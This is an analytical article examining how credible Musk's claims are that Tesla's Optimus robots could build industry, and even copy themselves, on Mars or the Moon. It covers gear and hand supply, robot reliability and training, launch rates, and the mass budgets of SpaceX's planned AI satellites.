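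**Hands.** Most of the electromechanical design has settled, but the hand has not. According to KSL, Musk wants fingers that survive heavy wear yet are "squishy enough to pick up delicate objects", with sensors that keep working through repeated use. These requirements conflict because soft materials wear quickly and the sensors have to sit close to the surface that wears. Human skin lasts despite the same problem because it grows back. In September, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relayed a report that the hands were breaking.

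The hand Tesla presented in late 2024 can move in 22 independent ways, with motors in the forearm pulling on cables that act as tendons. A finger that closed every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would close 2.6 million times a year. Musk said in October that Tesla still had to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. If robots lasted only a month, a line that made a million a year could never keep more than about 83,000 working. On Mars, the robots would also have to make their own replacement hands.

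**Gears.** Many robot joints use a type of precision reducer called a harmonic reducer. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup that has teeth around the outside. The plug presses the cup's teeth into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, and the reduction is

200 / (202 − 200) = 100

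The joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor, with up to 100 times the motor's turning force, minus losses to friction. The teeth mesh with almost no play, so the arm stops where it should. But the steel cup flexes twice with every turn of the motor, so at 3,000 turns a minute it flexes 360 million times in 1,000 hours.

A million Optimus robots would need about 14 million harmonic reducers, six times the world's present output, according to *马斯克重磅表态* (肖, 2026), a report on the December meeting. The figure may not be Tesla's. Modern Robotics & A.I. attributes the point about a gear shortage to a questioner. Musk replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make gears, but he named no suppliers. Fourteen per robot is plausible, because early versions of Optimus had 14 large rotating joints and 14 linear ones driven by screws.

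The figure implies a world output of about 2.3 million reducers a year, enough for 167,000 Optimus robots if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière estimated a higher number, 500,000 humanoids a year, perhaps because they counted factory capacity and included other types of reducer. Tesla's plan for Fremont exceeds both estimates, and its plan for Texas would need ten times as many reducers as the Fremont plan.

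Musk says that some of Tesla's new gear-cutting methods are more than ten times as productive as existing ones while keeping the necessary accuracy. If they work on a production line, gears may limit Optimus production for a few years rather than permanently. But in October a Tesla engineer said that the robot's custom gears still raised concerns about reliability, so Tesla also has to make them last.

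**Computer.** Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip, which has about ten times the computing power of its predecessor, AI4, into Optimus around April 2027 and expects volume production in the second quarter. Tesla had finished designing the chip by July 2026, but volume production comes only about six months before Musk's date for a useful robot made at scale, so any delay to the chip would probably delay the robot. Musk argues that existing chipmakers can't supply enough chips for Optimus in the long run, which is one of his reasons for building Terafab. Outside suppliers already make the robot's circuit boards and power electronics to Tesla's designs.

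### Whether Optimus helps to make Optimus

Musk told shareholders that Tesla was designing "machines that make machines". He was referring to production equipment, such as the new gear cutters, and an automation team in Germany does much of the work. According to 凤凰网科技, Tesla now makes nearly all of its own manufacturing equipment for Optimus. Having more of the production chain in one company could help anyone who tried to copy the whole chain elsewhere. But the equipment is conventional automation that people design and maintain, and it would be much the same if Tesla were making a product other than a robot.

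Optimus robots do very little in Tesla's factories. In January 2026, Musk said that Optimus had done some basic tasks there but was "not in usage in our factories in a material way" (Electrek, 2026). By September, according to The Information's sources, it was carrying out specific programmed tasks in closely controlled areas, where staff could watch it. Those accounts don't identify the tasks. An Optimus may have carried a part that was used in another Optimus, but Tesla would probably have publicised any larger contribution to building the robots.

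Suppose Optimus took over final assembly, and assembling one robot took 50 hours of work. A robot that worked 6,000 hours a year at human speed could assemble 120 others in that time. About 8,300 robots could then assemble a million a year, and even at a quarter of human speed, 33,000 would be enough. Within weeks of reaching full output, Tesla would have built more robots than it needed for final assembly.

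It would be tempting to conclude that the number of robots could grow 120-fold a year. It couldn't, because none of the quantities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on in the formula above would change. With 2.3 million reducers a year and 14 in each robot, output would stop at 167,000 however many robots stood on the line. Growth could continue only if robots also took over the work that comes before assembly:

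| Work that robots have taken over | What still limits their growth |
|---|---|
| Assembling robots from bought-in parts | Supply of every part |
| Also making the parts from bought-in metal, plastic and chips | Machine tools, materials and chips |
| Also building the machine tools and factories | Materials and chips |
| Also mining, refining and chipmaking | Energy, ore and building time |

Musk's phrase "entirely from local materials" describes only the last row, and Optimus hasn't reached the first.

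Having robots assemble Optimus would not save Tesla much money either. IIoT World puts the full cost of an American factory worker at $95,000 to $120,000 a year, so 50 hours of assembly would cost about $2,400 to $3,000. Musk says the cost of making an Optimus is approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, a driverless car that Tesla offers from $29,990. Assembly labour would then be about a tenth of the total. Robots would save more by doing the work inside the supply chain, which they would also have to do to replicate themselves.

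### Musk's forecasts so far

Musk announced the robot in August 2021, when Tesla had only a person in a costume to show. His main forecasts since then are below.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed a walking prototype in autumn 2022 |
| 2022 | Ready for production as early as 2023 | Tesla announced the start of production at Fremont in October 2026 |
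| April 2024 | Sales outside Tesla possible by the end of 2025 | No sales by December 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Hundreds at most |
| October 2025 | V3 unveiled in February or March 2026 | No public demonstration by late September 2026 |
| October 2025 | A line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | Most of the line installed by October 2026, at a small fraction of that rate |
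| January 2026 | No significant production until about the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week by August 2026 |
| January 2026 | Sales by the end of 2027 | Still the target |
| December 2026 | A useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

The forecasts from October 2025 come from Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The forecast for 2025 missed by the most. Musk said at the time that Tesla would probably fall short of 10,000 robots, but he still expected several thousand. Electrek found no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds, while New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds. Outsiders have had trouble checking such forecasts from the beginning. Investors were asking as early as July 2023 how many robots existed (Teslarati, 2023), and Musk didn't answer the same question in January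 2026.

Musk has been right that each stage would arrive, but his dates have often been years too early. In the 21 months between April 2024 and January 2026, his date for selling Optimus outside Tesla moved back by 24 months, so by his own forecasts the robot was getting no closer to customers. Since then the date has stayed at the end of 2027. Lambert called late 2027 a delay in an October headline, but Musk had already given that date at the World Economic Forum in January.

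His forecasts have also become more cautious. On an earnings call in 2026 he told investors that it was "impossible to predict" how fast production would grow, and mass production began somewhat earlier than he had suggested in January. This is some reason to trust the 2027 target more than the older ones, though one year without a delay is a short record. He has given no firm dates for the targets of a million and 10 million robots a year.

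### How credible the targets are

Tesla has already built complicated machines in very large numbers. It completed its ten-millionth car in the third quarter of 2026 and built 464,391 cars that quarter, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). At roughly 1.9 tonnes each, that quarter's cars weighed about 15 times as much as a million Optimus robots would, so moving enough material through a factory to build a million robots would not be new to Tesla.

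Sacra's *Tesla Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus* argues that the robot's batteries, motors, power electronics and factory automation overlap with those of Tesla's cars and energy products, and that rivals are only starting to build production systems. It cites a factory owned by the robot maker Agility, which has a peak capacity of just over 10,000 humanoids a year. Tesla can also afford a slow start. It held about $45 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, although its quarterly profit had fallen 43% in a year.

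But cars and Optimus overlap least in the parts that are holding Optimus back. Cars have no equivalent of the robot's hands, whose finger joints must survive millions of movements. Tesla's record with unfamiliar vehicles is also weaker than its record with the Model 3 and Model Y. According to Electrek, the Cybertruck, Tesla's steel pickup, took more than a year to go from first production to meaningful volume. Tesla had been making cars for well over a decade by then.

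Installed capacity is a poor guide to output, as Tesla warns investors. Its Texas plant can make more than 125,000 each of Cybertrucks and Cybercabs a year, or more than 62,500 vehicles a quarter in total. Yet in the third quarter Tesla built only 7,004 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y. The Cybercab was new and the Cybertruck had sold poorly, so Tesla may have been able to make more. Still, the gap suggests that a line designed for a million robots could run far below capacity for years, for lack of parts or customers.

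Some roboticists object to the human shape. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs Mind Robotics, a company that makes factory robots, told CNN that every independent movement needs a motor, an actuator, a gearbox and a drive. His company's robot has no legs because a factory floor doesn't require them. Scaringe is a competitor, but his point about the number of parts is hard to dispute. Two hands with 22 movements each add 44 to the 28 in the early robot's body, and a replicating system would have to copy each extra mechanism.

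The usual argument for a humanoid robot is that its shape suits places and tools designed for people. That is a good reason to build Optimus for kitchens and existing factories, but a weaker one on the Moon or Mars, where such places would have to be built first. A replicating industry there could use wheeled machines with simpler grippers for most jobs and keep humanoids for the few that need hands. It would then need to make fewer precision gears.

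Building many robots would also be of little value if they couldn't do useful work. 易 observes that the number of humanoids a company makes has so far been a poor guide to how much work they can do. Tesla plans to use the next 10,000 to 20,000 robots mainly for practice, in what it calls the Optimus Academy. A million robots that could perform only programmed tasks under supervision could not run a factory, let alone build one.

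## Working without people

Musk's claim requires Optimus to work without people beside it or steering it from Earth. In 2026, humanoids became reliable enough to repeat one simple task for hours or days. Running an industry also takes repair, fault-finding and planning. Early that year, robots could do only parts of comparable handling work, such as assembling furniture.

### What "by itself" demands

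Robots on Mars would have to handle everything from boulders to thin wires. When a machine failed, they would have to notice, find the cause and fix it, perhaps after making the spare part. The system would also need a plan covering years, because a decision in the first year may cause a shortage of furnace linings in the third.

Hauling is the job robots are closest to doing without people. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for Epoch AI, rated navigation as the most mature robot skill. Mines already use thousands of driverless trucks with little human oversight, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars. Handling objects is harder because it requires much more precision. A robot that is 10 cm off course can still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass.

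Whether the system grows or shrinks could depend on how well the robots repair each other. Suppose each robot works 20 hours a day and develops a fault every 1,000 hours, which is 7.3 faults a year. If the other robots can fix all but 1% of those faults, the system loses about 7% of its robots a year. If they can fix all but 10%, it loses 73% a year. A system that takes two years to copy itself adds only 50% a year, so it would shrink at the higher loss rate.

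Slow repairs would do less harm than failed ones. If a repair took a person five hours and a robot 25, about 2.5% of the robots could do all the repairs. But the robots have to succeed nearly every time, including on faults that nobody foresaw.

Planning is probably the easiest of these jobs for AI, since it needs information and computing but no physical work. Rivière and Denain expect general language and vision models to take on more of it, and Musk has said xAI's Grok will coordinate Optimus robots. But there are no records of how an industry behaves on Mars, so a planner would have to correct its assumptions as machines wore out and ores proved poorer than expected.

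### Signal delay

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance and sees the result of a command only after a radio signal has travelled to the robot and back. The round trip from Earth takes about 2.6 seconds for the Moon and roughly 6 to 44 minutes for Mars, depending on where the planets are.

Teleoperation on the Moon is possible but clumsy. If a part slips from a robot's hand at waist height, it lands after about 1.1 seconds, before images of the slip reach Earth. The operator has to move the hand a little, wait, look and move it again. Soviet crews drove the Lunokhod rovers across the Moon with this delay in the early 1970s. The delay would add about a minute to a task that needed 20 such corrections on the Moon. On Mars it would add between two and nearly 15 hours, so nobody on Earth could usefully steer a robot's hands there.

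People could still give advice. If each of a million robots needed five minutes of human help a day, about 10,400 people working eight-hour shifts could provide it. A robot on Mars could wait an hour for an engineer's opinion on a broken pump, and a 44-minute wait for a reply would hardly affect a decision about next year's furnaces. But about every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and interrupts communication for around two weeks, so the robots would have to manage without help for at least that long.

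Remote help would make an early lunar industry much easier to run. It would also weaken Musk's claim, because a system that depends on 10,400 helpers on Earth isn't working by itself.

### How a humanoid learns a task

The most capable robots now use a robot foundation model, a large neural network, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In simplified form, it computes

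a = f(o, s, g)

Here *o* is the camera images, *s* is the joint positions and any touch-sensor readings, *g* is the instruction, and *a* is the next short stretch of movement. The robot repeats the calculation many times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model of this kind from Figure, an American company that is one of Tesla's main competitors in humanoids. The model takes in images from the head and palms, touch from the fingertips and the state of the whole body, and controls every joint from the legs to the individual fingers.

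Engineers often start with a network that has already learned from images, text or video. They then add demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records what the robot sensed and how it moved. Training adjusts the network so that its output comes close to the recorded movements, for instance by making the average of

‖f(o, s, g) − a‖²

as small as possible over all the recordings.

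Such demonstrations are slow to collect. *EgoRecovery* (2026) measured about 50 an hour when people operated a robot and about 500 when they did the task with their own hands, which is a strong reason to film people instead. Figure pays for or gathers such video on a large scale through an app, and every 1,000 hours contain 373 different tasks and 1,146 different objects, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*.

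When a robot that only imitates makes a small error, its next movement is likely to be worse, because it is now in a position that no demonstration covered. *EgoRecovery* therefore trained robots on examples of people recovering from failures. Human recordings could replace only some of the robot recordings. A mixture of 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones worked better than a mixture of 20 robot recoveries and 600 human ones.

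Robots can gain experience in simulation without wearing out hardware. Figure used more than 200,000 simultaneous simulated environments, with randomly varied physical properties, to train the part of Helix 02 that handles balance and coordination. If the properties vary widely enough, the real world resembles another of the simulated environments. This works well for walking, but simulators model contact between fingers and soft, slippery or flexible objects less accurately.

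The robot then practises the task, a person or another AI model scores each attempt, and training makes successful movements more likely. On one task in *Facet-0* (2026), a new method of practice succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for an established method with the same data and budget. The new method also recovered from errors more often (81%, compared with 44%) and needed less human intervention (24%, compared with 47%).

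The last few per cent of reliability are the hardest to get. *“非人类员工”进汽车零部件工厂打工* (郑, 2026) describes a car-parts factory in Hangzhou that uses humanoids from the Chinese company Leju. Leju's chief executive said that a model might succeed only 30–40% of the time after its first broad training. More than a thousand hours of real robot data, and then a few hundred more on the specific job, bring it to about 95%, he said, but improving further takes data from robots already at work. Wang Song, who heads the technical committee of OpenLET, an open-source community that received the factory's data, said that nobody can stage a production line's oil stains, odd lighting and passers-by in a laboratory. Leju sells robots, so it has a commercial interest in saying that they need data from real workplaces, but the factory's experience fits the claim. The robots could not stand at first, and they needed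 about 15,000 practice attempts to learn to grip the parts.

### The Optimus Academy

Tesla's cars send back driving data from millions of journeys, but the company has no comparable fleet of Optimus robots to collect data. Musk hopes that the planned Academy of 10,000 to 20,000 robots will provide the missing data. "We actually need to make a lot of Optimi," he told investors on 21 October, according to *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026).

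Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, said the robots would first learn by watching people and then by "self-play". In chess, self-play means a program plays against itself, and the rules determine who won. A robot learning to fit a hose has no such rules, so Tesla will need a reliable way to judge each attempt. Something also has to put the hose back before the next attempt.

Stanciuc relays a report that trainers at Fremont make recordings with helmet cameras, and Qué!'s *Tesla pide a sus trabajadores que enseñen a trabajar a Optimus* (2026) describes employees who refuse to record data for a robot meant to replace human labour.

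An official of a Chinese open-source foundation told 郑 that a general robot model needs on the order of 10 million hours of physical interaction data, while only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. If 10,000 robots at the Academy each practised for ten hours a day, they would match the world's present stock in five days and reach 10 million hours in 100 days. With 20,000 robots, it would take half as long.

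This seems almost too easy, so hours are probably a poor measure. Ten thousand robots that fold the same towel learn little about anything else. To prepare for Mars, they would have to practise relining furnaces and replacing drill bits, so Tesla would first have to build the equipment for them to practise on. The robots would also have to last through the training, and at a few hundred a week, Tesla would need months to build even the smaller number.

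### What robots did unaided in 2026

Tesla has published little that would let outsiders measure what Optimus can do. Rivière and Denain reviewed a rubbish-disposal demonstration held in a training warehouse. Optimus picked up a bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in, but it didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin, tie it or walk anywhere.

Tesla's competitors have released more figures. In Hangzhou, 15 of Leju's humanoids load parts into machines. Humanoids at Xiaomi's electric-car factory sorted parts for a full shift, according to Maxam (2026) in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*. Sherwood News and heise online, in *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, covered a May livestream in which three of Figure's robots took turns placing packages barcode-down on a conveyor belt. *Learning-augmented robotic automation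 for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a test of a robot that inserts and solders cables on a working motor production line. Figure has also tested its robots on household chores in homes where they had never trained, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

| Task | Success rate | Speed | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning packages (Figure) | – | 1.5% fewer than an intern in ten hours | 200 hours |
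| Loading car parts (Leju) | 98% | More than 30 seconds a load; the factory wants 15 | About 1,000 hours in total |
| Sorting car parts (Xiaomi) | 98% in July, 90.2% in March | – | 8 hours |
| Inserting and soldering motor cables | 99.4% | 12.8% slower than experienced workers | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| Folding napkins (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | 60% of human speed | 24 hours without intervention |
| Tidying, making beds and folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes (Figure) | 56% | – | – |

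The napkin figures are from Rivière and Denain. Most of the others come from the companies themselves.

Figure's package run is the best evidence of endurance. The robots handled 249,560 packages without a hardware failure, and Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes the company's chief executive, Brett Adcock, as claiming "zero failures" after the first day. But the near-tie with the intern makes the robot look faster than it is compared with a practised worker. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that the robot took 4.05 seconds per package in 2025. Rivière and Denain judged it about four times slower than an average worker in an hour-long demonstration, which implies that a practised person takes about one second per package. By May 2026 the robots needed 2.9 seconds, so they may still have been nearly three times slower than an experienced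 sorter.

The motor line's result is also slightly worse when every delay is counted, because the 12.8% leaves out safety pauses. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, or 172 seconds each, while a worker takes 141 seconds, so the robot was about 22% slower overall. But it failed only twice in 324 operations, which is a very good result for flexible cables because they are notoriously difficult for robots. The finished motors also passed the factory's normal quality checks.

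Salvador reports that in a ten-month pilot at BMW's factory in South Carolina in 2025, Figure's previous robot model moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. BMW installed extra barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage for the pilot. In a later trial there, the robots moved components from containers to trolleys, and a BMW vice president conceded that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

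These rates are high enough for a factory with people nearby. They are too low for long chains of work without help. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p* and recovers unaided from a share *r* of its failures, it completes *n* steps without human help with probability

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If Optimus succeeded at each step 98% of the time and could not recover from failures, it would complete 100 steps in a row only 13% of the time. If it could recover from 81% of its failures, as *Facet-0* did on a different task, that figure would rise to 68%. Learning to recover may therefore help more than raising first-attempt success by another percentage point.

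Accounts of these tests don't always count human help the same way. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes a strict rule, under which a robot repeats its task for a fixed period, usually an hour. An intervention is counted whenever a cycle exceeds a time limit or an operator stops the robot, so a robot that gets stuck and waits for help has failed.

Some robot demonstrations rely partly on human operators. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and talked to guests while staff remotely controlled part of what they did. The home robot NEO, from 1X, has basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote human expert for harder chores. Rivière and Denain thought NEO's plant-watering demonstration was not autonomous. They also noted that Loki Robotics' cleaning machines needed teleoperation in many unusual situations. These products may be useful on Earth, but they are little evidence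 of what a robot could do on Mars.

None of the tests in the table involves repairing a machine. The nearest tasks in Rivière and Denain's February 2026 survey are connecting cables inside a computer case and assembling furniture. No robot had attempted the full cable task, though the battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. The best furniture example was a robot in Berkeley that positioned one type of plank while a person drove in the screws. Precision has improved since then. *Facet-0*, from September, placed parts to within about 0.5 mm, compared with about 5 mm for an earlier leading model. It also finished its task 40% faster than an expert operating the robot by hand.

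People also still prepare the robots' work. When the Hangzhou factory switches products, engineers spend two to three hours adjusting the machines. A manager there hopes robots will eventually adjust more than 20 workstations overnight. A factory on Mars would need robots to make these adjustments from the start.

### Legs, hands and a planet without tools

RJ Scaringe, the Rivian chief who objects to legs and extra joints, also told CNN that factory robots don't need a spine and that the human body evolved for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. KSL carries the interview, along with comments from the unnamed head of another robotics company. That executive recommends wheels for flat floors and four legs, perhaps with wheels on the ends, for rough ground, and doubts that a human hand is the best general-purpose gripper.

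Carmakers that use robots have similar doubts. Carscoops quotes General Motors' product chief, Sterling Anderson, who accepts that hands are useful in a factory but says "it's not clear that legs are". Ben Armstrong, who heads an industrial research centre at MIT, warned that a humanoid can be "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Rivière and Denain also found that the humanoid shape was rarely the best for industrial work.

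Legs also use more energy than wheels. Figure's current humanoid runs for about five hours on a charge, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours. Wheels do worse on slopes and rough terrain, which are common on Mars, but a settlement could level the ground where most of the work takes place.

The usual defense of humanoid robots is that they suit "a world optimized for the human form", as Contrary Research writes of Figure's aim. Their owners can also give them new jobs by changing the software. In 2021, Musk called the Tesla robot a potential "generalized substitute for human labor" (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk*).

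Most of this advantage disappears on an empty planet, where the first tools could have handles designed to fit any gripper, but two parts of the argument still hold.

Existing engineering knowledge is one reason to give robots human-like hands, even where no people work. Pumps, lathes and furnaces have bolts and hatches that human hands can reach, and their repair manuals assume a human mechanic, so an industry that copies these designs benefits from robots with similar hands. Human-like hands also make it easier to learn from recordings of people, which *EgoRecovery* found ten times quicker to collect. AI might make it easy to redesign every machine for simpler grippers, but the new designs would have no service history.

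Standardisation also favours a single versatile robot body, though it doesn't have to be humanoid. A replicating industry has to make every part of every machine it uses, so each specialised type of robot adds to the parts it must make. Robots of the same type can also share spare parts, including hands taken from broken robots.

Both arguments support arms and hands much more than legs. The best general worker for Mars may be a robot with a human-like upper body on wheels or four legs. Awkward places may need a few two-legged robots, if any.

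### Whether faster AI research will solve the problem

A robot's control system is software, so faster AI research should speed up robotics too. If AI systems do more of that research, they might find training methods that need less data, build more accurate simulators and judge practice attempts better than people do.

Recent results make this plausible. Between March and July 2026, the failure rate of Xiaomi's robots fell from 9.8% to 2%. Figure's success rate in unfamiliar homes was 56% with its human video and 8% or 9% without it (Fox gives the lower number and Salvador the higher). Fox adds that results improved steadily with more video. *Facet-0* took 10.5 minutes to adapt to a changed task and reach a 90% success rate, while an older method took 35 minutes.

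The shortage of data also looks less serious than it did. Brad Porter, a former head of robotics at Amazon, told Fortune (2024) that robots had no equivalent of the text on the internet. By November 2026, according to Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026), Figure was receiving 81 minutes of video every second, or about 117,000 hours a day.

Video of people can't fully replace experience with robots, however. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops robot foundation models, found that, given the same human video, its models represented human and robot movements very differently unless they had first trained on a large and varied set of robot data. A company with many working robots would therefore also learn more from its video, which is a good argument for Musk's Academy.

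Physical tests are harder to speed up. If a share *f* of development time goes into research that AI makes *s* times faster, and the rest goes into building and testing hardware at the old speed, development as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose research takes 60% of development time. Making research ten times faster would make development only about 2.2 times faster, and even instant research would make it only 2.5 times faster. The true share is unknown, and AI could also shorten hardware work by ruling out bad designs before anyone builds them. But someone still has to build each new robot hand and find out how it breaks.

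Large numbers of robots help with only some of these tests. Ten thousand robots can gather ten years' worth of working hours in less than nine hours, which is an excellent way to find rare handling mistakes but can't show how ten years affect a seal, a cable or a bearing. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat, dust and heavy loads, but they have to know in advance which kinds of damage matter.

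Control may therefore stop being the main obstacle within a few years, especially for planning, fault-finding and learning new tasks. Skilled touch will probably take longer because it depends on sensors and hands as well as software. Years of operation without human maintenance will take longest to demonstrate, because greater intelligence doesn't shorten the test. Tesla could begin such a test on Earth by putting robots in charge of a small parts factory, keeping people out for a year and delaying every message from outside by 22 minutes.

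## The plan for a terawatt a year and factories on the Moon

SpaceX has a commercial reason to send robots to the Moon even if they never copy themselves. It wants factories there to build satellites that carry AI computers. Musk published this plan the day before he called Optimus the first Von Neumann machine. The factories would use a lot of local material, but they would make satellites instead of more factories, and the chips would come from Earth.

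### The merger memo

Musk set out the plan in a memo of 2 February 2026 announcing SpaceX's merger with xAI. SpaceX posted the memo on its website, according to Scientific American. Musk argued that data centres on Earth need immense amounts of power and cooling, whereas satellites have almost constant sunlight. He estimated that in two to three years "the lowest cost way to generate AI compute will be in space", as The Space Review quotes him.

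Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would carry the satellites. TechSpot quotes Musk's scenario of "launches every hour carrying 200 tons per flight". A million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per ton, would add 100 GW a year. Musk also saw a path to launching 1 TW a year from Earth, according to Telecompetitor. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes him as writing that lunar factories and a mass driver could go further, putting 500 to 1,000 TW of AI satellites into deep space each year.

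| Stage | AI compute added a year | Mass of satellites at 100 kW a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Launches from Earth | 100 GW | 1 million tonnes |
| Later launches from Earth | 1 TW | 10 million tonnes |
| Lunar factories and mass driver | 500–1,000 TW | 5–10 billion tonnes |

American power stations generate about 0.5 TW on average. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, so the last row describes an industry that ships several times that mass in finished satellites every year.

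The table shows yearly additions. If each satellite lasted five years, launching 1 TW a year would build up a fleet of 5 TW. After that, new satellites would only replace dead ones.

Musk wrote that the lunar satellites could harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power". The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Adding a steady 1,000 TW of capacity a year, the satellites would take about a billion years to intercept 1% of that, even if the panels intercepted four times as much sunlight as they turned into electricity and no satellite ever failed. To get there sooner, the factories would have to multiply, so this part of the memo does depend on something like a Von Neumann machine.

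### A launch every ten minutes

Hourly flights of 200 tonnes would carry

24 × 365 × 200 = 1.75 million tonnes

a year, or 175 GW of satellites. That is more than enough for Musk's first target but only about a sixth of a terawatt. One terawatt takes 10 million tonnes, or 50,000 flights, which means a launch every ten and a half minutes, day and night.

The current Starship is designed to carry less than the one in the memo. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June prospectus for its share sale, lists a design payload of 100 tonnes for version 3 of the rocket, which the company hopes to double in later versions. At 100 tonnes per flight, a terawatt a year would require a launch about every five minutes.

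SpaceX carries far less today. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told investors on 4 August that 78 launches had put 1,041 tonnes into orbit in the first half of 2026, according to a transcript from SpaceX (2026). At that rate, it would carry about 2,080 tonnes a year, below the "roughly 2,500" Musk gave on the same call.

| Launch rate | Payload per flight | Mass a year | Compute, if all of it were AI satellites |
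|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's rate in early 2026 | 13 tonnes on average | 2,080 tonnes | 0.2 GW |
| One Starship a day | 100 tonnes | 36,500 tonnes | 3.7 GW |
| One an hour | 100 tonnes | 876,000 tonnes | 88 GW |
| One an hour | 200 tonnes | 1.75 million tonnes | 175 GW |
| One every ten and a half minutes | 200 tonnes | 10 million tonnes | 1 TW |

Musk told investors that SpaceX aimed to launch well over a million tonnes a year, and probably 10 million eventually. Even from his own starting figure, reaching 10 million would take a 4,000-fold increase, or 12 doublings. Everything SpaceX launched from its founding to March 2026 weighed about 7,400 tonnes, less than 0.1% of 10 million.

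The difficulty with fifty thousand flights a year is making the largest rocket ever built as routine as an airliner. That rate is 137 flights a day, which is not many for a busy airport. Fuel would not rule it out. If each launch burned 5,000 tonnes of propellant, a little over a fifth of it methane, the flights would use methane equal to about 7% of America's natural gas production.

Starship came closer to that in 2026. It reached orbit for the first time in September and released 26 Starlink communications satellites, according to Wheatley (2026) in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*. On 13 November SpaceX launched Starship's 15th test flight, planning to catch both stages with the launch tower's mechanical arms. It had caught the booster on three earlier flights but diverted this one to the sea for safety, Boyle (2026) reported in *SpaceX Launches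 Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*. PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship soars into orbit after booster malfunction thwarts double catch attempt* (2026) attributes the diversion to a booster malfunction. The upper stage flew for 22.5 hours and was caught by the tower the next day, the first time an upper stage had been caught this way, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

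Catching the ship matters because a terawatt a year would be hopeless if SpaceX had to build a new upper stage for every flight. But SpaceX still has to show that it can refly the same ships quickly. In *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*, Lausson (2026) reports that the next flight will use a new booster and a new ship. Lausson expected it in December, but 10 December had disappeared from the US aviation regulator's documents, and the first Starship launch from Florida might have to wait until February.

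In August Musk predicted that Starship would fly at least once a day within about a year. Between May and November 2026, it flew roughly once every two months, so SpaceX would have to fly it about 60 times as often by next August. Daily flights of 100 tonnes would carry about 15 times the mass SpaceX launches now, but would supply less than half a per cent of the planned terawatt a year.

### Ten kilograms for each kilowatt

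At 100 kW per tonne, a satellite has 10 kg of mass for each kilowatt of computing. That 10 kg has to include the processors, solar panels, radiators, frame, thrusters and antennas.

Sunlight near Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that convert a quarter of it need about 2.9 square metres for each kilowatt. The computer turns nearly all of that electricity into heat, and a vacuum can't carry heat away as air does, so the satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator with both sides facing dark space gives off

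q = 2εσT⁴

watts per square metre, where *T* is its temperature in kelvins, *σ* is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and *ε* measures how well the surface radiates. With *ε* = 0.9 and a temperature of 57 °C, *q* is about 1,200 watts, so each kilowatt needs another 0.8 square metres.

If panels and radiators weighed 1.5 kg per square metre on average, they would take up nearly 6 kg of the 10 kg allowed per kilowatt, leaving about 4 kg for the computer and everything else. A rack of 72 NVIDIA processors from the generation before last weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kW, or 11 kg per kilowatt, so the rack alone would exceed the whole allowance.

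Much of a rack's weight is frame and cooling equipment that a satellite could replace with something lighter. SpaceX plans to do this with Starmind, an AI satellite built around NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system. Musk told investors that its layout would radically simplify the normal rack and be so good that SpaceX would also use it on the ground. The figure of 100 kW per tonne therefore looks ambitious but not impossible. If the satellites reached only 50 kW per tonne, every tonnage and launch rate above would double.

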